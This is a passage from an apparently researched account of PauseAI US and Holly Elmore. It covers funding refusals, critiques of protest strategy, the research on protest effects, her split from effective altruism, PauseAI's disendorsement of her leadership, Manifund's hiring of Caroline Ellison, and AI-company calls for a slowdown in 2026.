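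Jacobine thought PauseAI was copying the climate movement without the scientific consensus that climate activists can invoke, and compared its protests to Extinction Rebellion staging a blockade in the mid-nineteenth century. Others replied that the late 1980s, when climate scientists were first testifying to the US Senate, were a better comparison. Elmore joined in months later, in May 2025, and asked how people thought such consensuses come about. She argued that acting as though an issue matters helps produce them.

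Jacobine also objected to PauseAI's allies. A coalition with artists, copyright lobbyists and environmentalists might end up fighting image generators, which do not threaten human survival, or burden independent researchers while the largest companies carried on. PauseAI US wanted such a coalition. It told the forum that its community included actors, climate activists and campaigners against deepfakes, and that a pause would serve all of them without forcing anyone to rank the dangers. Jason doubted that people worried about extinction could beat the industry alone. He reasoned that if their allies were strong enough to pull the coalition off course, the safety advocates were probably too weak to win without them.

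In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, PauseAI asked for money to build such a movement, which it called a badly neglected way to reduce existential risk from AI. A later critic replied that the movement might do harm by succeeding, because when inexperienced organizers create political will, more skilled operators soon take control of it. The critic's example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was supposed to protect the American public from the railroads but may have ended up serving the railroad companies. The same objection applies to Elmore's 2023 plan to unite a large public behind a simple message, because such a message leaves the details of any law to whoever drafts it.

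### Refusals and conflicts of interest

After the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave PauseAI US nothing in its main round, one forum user asked what the fund had said and raised a concern about adverse selection. When several funders have examined a project and declined, the one who finally funds it may be the one who overrates it. The same user also saw the opposite risk, that a community could miss good projects by deferring to a few grantmakers.

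The refusals were weak evidence, because a funder may decline a project it thinks is harmful or one that just fell short, and outsiders can't tell which. As a rule of thumb, Dickens even avoided groups that Open Philanthropy had funded, because he thought it favored organizations that behaved respectably, played down extinction risk and would not work against AI companies. PauseAI US did later get institutional funding. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a $200,000 grant to the group, twice what the whole Manifund appeal had raised.

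Some commenters suggested that financial conflicts of interest may have played a part in the refusals. One wrote that many major funders in effective altruism held personal investments in AI companies, which might explain why work to slow AI got so little funding. Another commenter noted that the fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, had invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, but was unsure that this mattered because, as far as they knew, Tallinn did not make the fund's decisions, though he presumably had a veto. Someone replied that Tallinn let others choose the grants because of this conflict, and that those people might favor the industry more than they realized.

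Someone who seemed to know the fund well wrote that Tallinn generally did not vote on grants, but that conflicts of interest were probably not the reason. A reader with a background in climate work was still uneasy and compared the grantmakers to journalists who censor themselves without being told to. This reader wanted donors to pay somebody independent to investigate.

The investments are public, but nobody in the thread showed that they had affected a decision. Elmore's own funding history counts against the simplest version of the charge, because Tallinn's money had paid for pause advocacy more than once. Her largest grant in 2023 came from Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn mainly financed, and the fund's speculation grants helped to keep PauseAI US going in 2024. A subtler bias is harder to rule out. Elmore (2023) had already complained that people in AI safety were committed to strategies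 that required the labs' cooperation, and such people can be reluctant to fund a protest even if they own no shares in the labs.

### Samin's case against PauseAI US

Mikhail Samin, who had accused Elmore of misleading people about the February 2024 protest at OpenAI, went further than the other critics. In reply to Dickens's donation post, he wrote that gifts to PauseAI US did more harm than good. He found some of its work exciting and had helped where he could, but he did not trust it to avoid actions that might backfire badly. He advised Dickens to give to PauseAI if he had to choose one of the two, and everyone else to give elsewhere.

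Besides the protest, Samin cited a claim once made on PauseAI's website that bad actors would more likely than not use AI to hack everything and cause society to collapse. He argued that anybody who knew about cybersecurity would stop listening at that point and be harder to persuade later. PauseAI's leaders changed the text after he spoke to them. The example is reasonable, but it concerns PauseAI, the organization he ranked higher.

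Dickens had read the whole exchange about the protest. He agreed that the message was misleading but did not think it looked like intentional deception, which would have nearly ruled out a gift. The mistake lowered his expectations of future protests somewhat, and a pattern of such mistakes would have worried him more. He could imagine a more competent protest group than PauseAI US, but he thought most groups that might exist in its place would be worse. He gave $5,000 each to PauseAI US and Samin's project, which tests which messages about AI risk persuade people. Both gifts were sensible, given how little anyone knew about the public's reactions.

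### What research on protest can settle

In 2025, Dickens reviewed the academic literature on protest and gave most weight to natural experiments, in which chance, rather than a researcher, creates the groups being compared. He judged it highly likely that protests can work in some settings, but was unsure how far the results generalize.

The best-known of these experiments, *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and colleagues, 2013), uses rain to study the effect of the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held across the United States on 15 April 2009. A county with many angry conservatives will have a large rally and many Republican votes even if the rally changes no one's mind, so simply comparing large and small rallies cannot show whether they affected votes. Rain keeps some people at home, however, and once researchers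 allow for how often it usually rains in each place, the weather on one day is unrelated to local politics. If dry counties later vote differently from rainy ones, the likely cause is their larger rallies.

Where the weather was good, the local movement grew stronger, Republicans won more votes in the 2010 elections, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each additional protester produced well over one additional Republican vote.

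This is good evidence against the view that protest merely reveals opinions people already hold, but it applies poorly to 25 people outside Meta's office. The Tea Party drew huge crowds in hundreds of places on the same day, and its supporters had a party to vote for the following year. The comparison based on rain is also between bigger and smaller rallies, so it doesn't show whether a tiny protest is better than none. Moreover, the Tea Party succeeded by pulling one party further from the other, and Elmore's critics feared that AI safety would become polarized in the same way.

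*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) more directly tests Elmore's belief that a radical demand makes moderate ones look reasonable. It reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers varied how radical the other group was but kept the description of the moderates the same. When the other group was radical, participants saw the moderates as less radical and supported them more.

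But the effect came from radical tactics, such as property destruction, and not from a radical agenda. PauseAI US combines a sweeping demand with protests that Elmore wanted to keep "unimpeachable". The experiments therefore give little support to the mechanism she relied on, and none to the fear that an extreme demand discredits others working on the same issue. If anything, they suggest that PauseAI US would gain from comparison with Stop AI, a separate group whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Even that is uncertain, because the participants were judging familiar causes in a survey, while many people who see an AI protest are new to the subject.

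## How PauseAI US parted from Manifund, effective altruism and PauseAI

PauseAI US no longer needed Manifund once it had its own charity status. It spent 2025 building a network of volunteers. In an appeal late that year, Elmore put the annual budget at $440,000, about 50% more than the plan she had shown donors on Manifund. She hoped to raise $1 million in 2026 to build a reserve and hire beyond her staff of three. The Future of Life Institute's $200,000 grant to PauseAI US, published in May 2026, would cover a little over five months at that budget. The grant was for telling the public that nobody should build powerful AI before people know how to make it safe, a message close to the slogan Elmore had proposed in 2023.

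PauseAI US claims more than 50 local groups in 25 states, 194 meetings with lawmakers and over 5,000 calls and emails to them. In November 2024 it had reported talks with 16 congressional offices, so its lobbying has clearly grown, although these are its own figures and a meeting doesn't guarantee a lawmaker's vote. The calls and emails are less impressive, because even if all of them had gone to Congress, they would average about nine per member.

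In April 2026 the organization brought its volunteers to Washington for a conference. *PauseCon US* described the planned schedule: a day of training, a day of meetings with the offices of the volunteers' own members of Congress, and then the group's largest demonstration so far, outside the Capitol. One participant, writing in a personal capacity in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), thought the event "really, really good" and wanted more work like it.

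By the middle of the year Elmore had moved from San Francisco to Washington. She told Liron Shapira why in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an episode of his interview show Doom Debates. She had expected to spend much of her time protesting against companies, but now thought it mattered more that constituents talk to their representatives. Other groups had taken up street protest. She also put the chance of disaster at 50 to 60 percent, up from her earlier estimate. Her tactics had become more conventional, but she had lost allies, mostly because her language about people in AI safety had become harsher.

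### The quarrel with effective altruists

In her late-2025 appeal on the EA Forum, Elmore told readers that she no longer considered herself one of them. She wrote that effective altruism had once been about doing the most good anywhere but was now "about working at an AI lab or wishing you could". She thought that people who hoped to work at a lab used demands for rigor to avoid asking whether a pause was right. She also accused Open Philanthropy of misleading her in 2023 about why it would not explore a pause, and of serving Anthropic's interests, but the post contained no evidence for that.

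She wrote, for example, that effective altruists had stayed away from her protests and then cited the small crowds as a reason to dismiss the strategy. She was also tired of arguing. The forum's 2024 donation election had taken a great deal of her time. PauseAI US had ranked well but won none of the prize money, though some readers donated separately. She now expected effective altruists to support a pause once it became popular, whatever she said to them.

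Several readers objected that Elmore was lumping together people who disagreed with one another. One of them checked the forum's votes and found that the 2024 election result was good and that most of her posts on AI over two years had won more approval than disapproval. Elmore narrowed the charge in reply, saying she thought that younger and less involved readers liked the idea of a pause about as much as the general public did, and that her conflict was with the core community in the Bay Area. That claim is more defensible, and it fits her trouble with funders better than it fits a post addressed to everyone.

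She also misjudged at least one critic. When a reader doubted that an angry tone would win support, Elmore accused him of threatening not to care about the problem because she had made him uncomfortable. Someone who knew the reader replied that he was the kind of person she should want to hire. He had worked with Felix De Simone, her organizing director, on a project arguing for grassroots lobbying of Congress, the person said.

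Others welcomed the tone. One thought it would attract people who still cared about AI risk but were tired of effective altruism's manners. Another remembered that in 2019 the movement had more willing volunteers than it had work for, and regretted letting them drift away when something like PauseAI could have used them. A more skeptical reader asked what the advocacy had achieved, what it had cost, and why Elmore was so confident if she had no figures. Those questions seem a fairer test than politeness, and counts of meetings and emails only partly answer them.

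### One name, several groups

Outsiders had trouble telling the protest groups apart. In the same discussion, a reader blamed PauseAI for disrupting a talk by the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, then learned from a friend that Stop AI had done it. Elmore replied that Stop AI had more or less stolen her group's name after she expelled Stop AI's founders from PauseAI for wanting to do illegal and disruptive things.

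The confusion became more serious in April 2026, after an attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Fortune reported a link between the suspect and PauseAI's Discord server. The link is weak evidence against PauseAI because the server was open to newcomers. In 2024 PauseAI US had told a donor that people of any nationality could join that server and start volunteering right away. PauseAI US ran a separate server, but Fortune's article covered PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI together. It appeared on 15 April, the day after the Washington conference was due to end.

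Stop AI faced new questions about its past actions against OpenAI. In a reply on X reported by Fortune, it said it had always been nonviolent and had removed two men, one of them a cofounder, in 2025. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, the group had earlier accused a senior member of renouncing nonviolence and assaulting a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons, and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies.

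### PauseAI's own plan

About two months after the attack, PauseAI published a strategy and an appeal for funds. Maxime Fournes, its new chief executive, and his colleague Matilda da Rui began by describing an imagined member of the European Parliament who hears an expert briefing and believes it, but does nothing because no voter has ever raised the subject with her. A real member, Saskia Bricmont, had told them in Brussels that she agreed with them but needed more public support. On this account, experts supply the argument, and constituents' letters show a politician how many voters will remember the issue at the next election, so it hardly matters whether the letters are well written.

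PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years, across more than 15 countries. PauseAI US planned to spend nearly three-quarters as much in one year. PauseAI's most visible success was a march in London in February 2026, which it organized with groups concerned about present-day harms. About 300 people walked from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta, and PauseAI called it the largest AI safety protest to date. *One year of PauseAI UK* puts the British group's costs at around £100,000 a year and estimates that attendance at its protests doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, a march of 300 would grow to about 3,200 in two years, which would be remarkable for this cause but modest for a national movement.

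A marcher who supported PauseAI disputed its account of the closing assembly. The strategy post said that people worried about current harms had "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" there. The marcher, who was there, saw no convergence. By the marcher's account, people sat at tables of about eight and listed their concerns, and the organizers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march. The marcher also complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned extinction.

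The post discussed more carefully how a movement can go wrong. It addressed each of the fears donors had raised about Elmore's work in 2024 with a safeguard.

| Danger | PauseAI's safeguard |
|---|---|
| Other causes pull the movement off course | A charter that chapters may add to but not contradict, and a brand license that PauseAI can revoke |
| The issue becomes partisan | Language and alliances chosen to suit the whole political mainstream |
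| The public sees the movement as hostile to technology | No association with general anti-AI feeling |
| Violent people attach themselves to it | A public break with anyone who advocates violence |

Two objections in the comments were harder to answer. One commenter liked the strategy but had not donated because PauseAI did not operate in the United States or China, where companies build the most capable systems. He guessed that a treaty was three times as likely if the push began with American policymakers instead of Australian ones, but admitted he had no evidence for the number. Australian volunteers replied that middle powers could put proposals to the United States and China without either appearing to give in.

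Another commenter pointed out that the US government had banned Fable, an Anthropic model, without any visible public pressure. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without an organized public. But he argued that another executive can undo such a decision overnight, and that a lasting international agreement needs voters behind it. The reply is reasonable, though it makes the movement's contribution harder to observe, since the movement would mainly be keeping a policy in place.

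PauseAI said its money would run out in October 2026. It needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned.

### The disendorsement

None of PauseAI's safeguards gave it much control over PauseAI US, a separate legal entity. The strategy post mentioned the American group only as having different leadership and a different approach. Elsewhere, PauseAI had listed the group among the national organizations in its network.

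Dave Kasten, who works in AI safety, thought this was not fully candid. In the comments on PauseAI's post, he wrote that Elmore had repeatedly attacked him for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended, and had compared him to a supporter of slavery. He had asked both organizations to object, and neither had. He did not tell people to stop giving to PauseAI US, and had recommended it to some whose values it suited. But he would not donate to it while Elmore was associated with it, or to PauseAI while it shared a name with her organization and did not say how closely the two had been linked at the start. Da Rui replied that the groups' history was too long for that post and that PauseAI would return to it.

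Alvaro Cuba, the development director of PauseAI US, defended Elmore, his boss. He wrote that people who join AI companies otherwise hear only praise on Twitter, and that somebody should tell them the work is wrong. He added that the organization's top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional offices in their home districts. Kasten and another commenter thought he was avoiding the complaint, which was about personal attacks, not criticism of the industry. Elmore had made the two hard to separate by declaring that her tweets represented the worldview of PauseAI US.

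Around the start of September 2026, PauseAI's chief executive emailed its volunteers to announce that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership", though American volunteers remained welcome. The chief executive approved of pointing out harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character as incompatible with nonviolence, and argued that people in AI safety were beginning to change their minds about a pause and that the movement should make it easy for them.

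Elmore had answered this kind of criticism long before. In June she wrote that there was no "right" way to tell people they should not work for AI companies, because their own wrongdoing was why they rejected the message. Readers of her essays summarized her other arguments: the situation is an emergency, people easily ignore polite criticism, an angry confrontation may be the first step toward changing someone's mind, and public callouts bring in donations and recruits.

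Shapira, who describes himself as a member of PauseAI US in good standing, gave the most considered defense of Elmore. He argued that if AI is likely to kill everyone, people who knowingly speed it up are doing wrong, and it would be strange if nobody judged them for it. He valued Elmore for going further than he did, because it made it easier for others to follow. He also thought she often judged people on a personal impression without giving reasoning that could persuade a neutral reader, and he had told her so on his show. When a commenter asked for evidence that harsh moral condemnation changes opinions, Shapira offered only his own observation that people rarely let themselves think something until they have seen somebody else express it.

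Even people who disliked Elmore's conduct criticized PauseAI's stated reason. Several commenters found it absurd to treat a judgment of character as violence, since people need such judgments to decide whom to trust. One of them wrote that if her accusations were unfair, the right rule was to make accurate ones. A more practical proposal was for organizations to state what a company had done and let individuals draw conclusions about its leaders.

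The dispute over violence was partly about an essay in which Elmore imagined Nuremberg-style trials for people who had built dangerous AI. One critic took this as a call for state violence and said that safety researchers who feared prosecution would be unlikely to help a pause movement. Others objected to punishing people under laws that did not exist when they acted. A defender answered that societies use fair trials in place of violence, and that existing laws against reckless endangerment might already apply. Calling for a trial is different from encouraging an attack, but it may still be poor strategy for a group that wants employees of AI companies to change sides.

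The practical case for separating was much stronger. One volunteer wrote that he had hesitated to join PauseAI's British group because he assumed it endorsed Elmore's approach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of advanced AI, did not endorse all of PauseAI's reasoning, but said that in its place he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change the name. Another commenter suspected that money explained the email's odd logic. According to this commenter, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had refused to finance advocacy or anything resembling a call for violence, and PauseAI, short of funds, had become anxious not to offend. Nobody produced documents to support this, but PauseAI had only weeks of money left by its own estimate, so it had good reason to care what funders thought.

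### Manifund and Caroline Ellison

The break with Manifund was over its hiring of Caroline Ellison and had nothing to do with protest. *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) announced the hire on 11 September 2026. Ellison had headed Alameda Research, a trading firm tied to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and had gone to prison for her part in the fraud. She had used the name "Carol" with Manifund's users since starting a trial period in July. The news site Protos also covered the hire in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (Piancey, 2026).

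PauseAI US then put an undated notice on its Manifund page saying that it no longer worked with the site because of the hire, and calling Ellison an "FTX fraud felon". The organization lost little funding by leaving, since it had raised no money there for almost two years.

Chen had already tried to answer such objections in the announcement. He wrote that Ellison had admitted her faults, helped to repay creditors and served her sentence, and that he believed in redemption. She had also built a tool that found errors in Manifund's records worth five or six figures. He apologized for the pseudonym and said it compromised the site's transparency, but he still thought he had been right to use it. He also felt indebted to FTX's charitable fund, which had given his earlier company its seed money. One commenter replied that most of these were personal reasons and asked whether he had considered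 other candidates.

Toon (2026) reported in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* that the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism wrote that Ellison had not done the work to regain the community's trust. The Centre would stop giving Manifund a platform, such as recruiting booths at its events. Chen acknowledged that the affair might be "lights out for Manifund". PauseAI US thus reached the same conclusion as one of the central institutions of effective altruism, even though Elmore had left the movement.

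### When AI companies asked for a slowdown

While these alliances were breaking up, the idea of slowing AI gained support within AI companies, where Elmore had least expected it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September the heads of several leading companies called for a slowdown. Fight for the Future's *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) described these appeals as calls for a "pause", though that word covers a range of positions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a slower pace but opposed a general pause, so his position still differed from Elmore's.

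There is no good evidence that the protests led to these calls. Elmore told Shapira that her demonstrations in San Francisco had "seeded some stuff", which is possible, but she also credited a book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with bringing in new volunteers and influencing Senator Bernie Sanders. *Crunch Time is Now*, an appeal to activists on Fournes's forum page, attributed the sudden opening in public debate to events after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Some of the influence probably ran the other way. A commenter on PauseAI's strategy post observed that recent announcements by the three top AI companies, and by some of their employees, had made it easier for anyone else to stand up for a pause.
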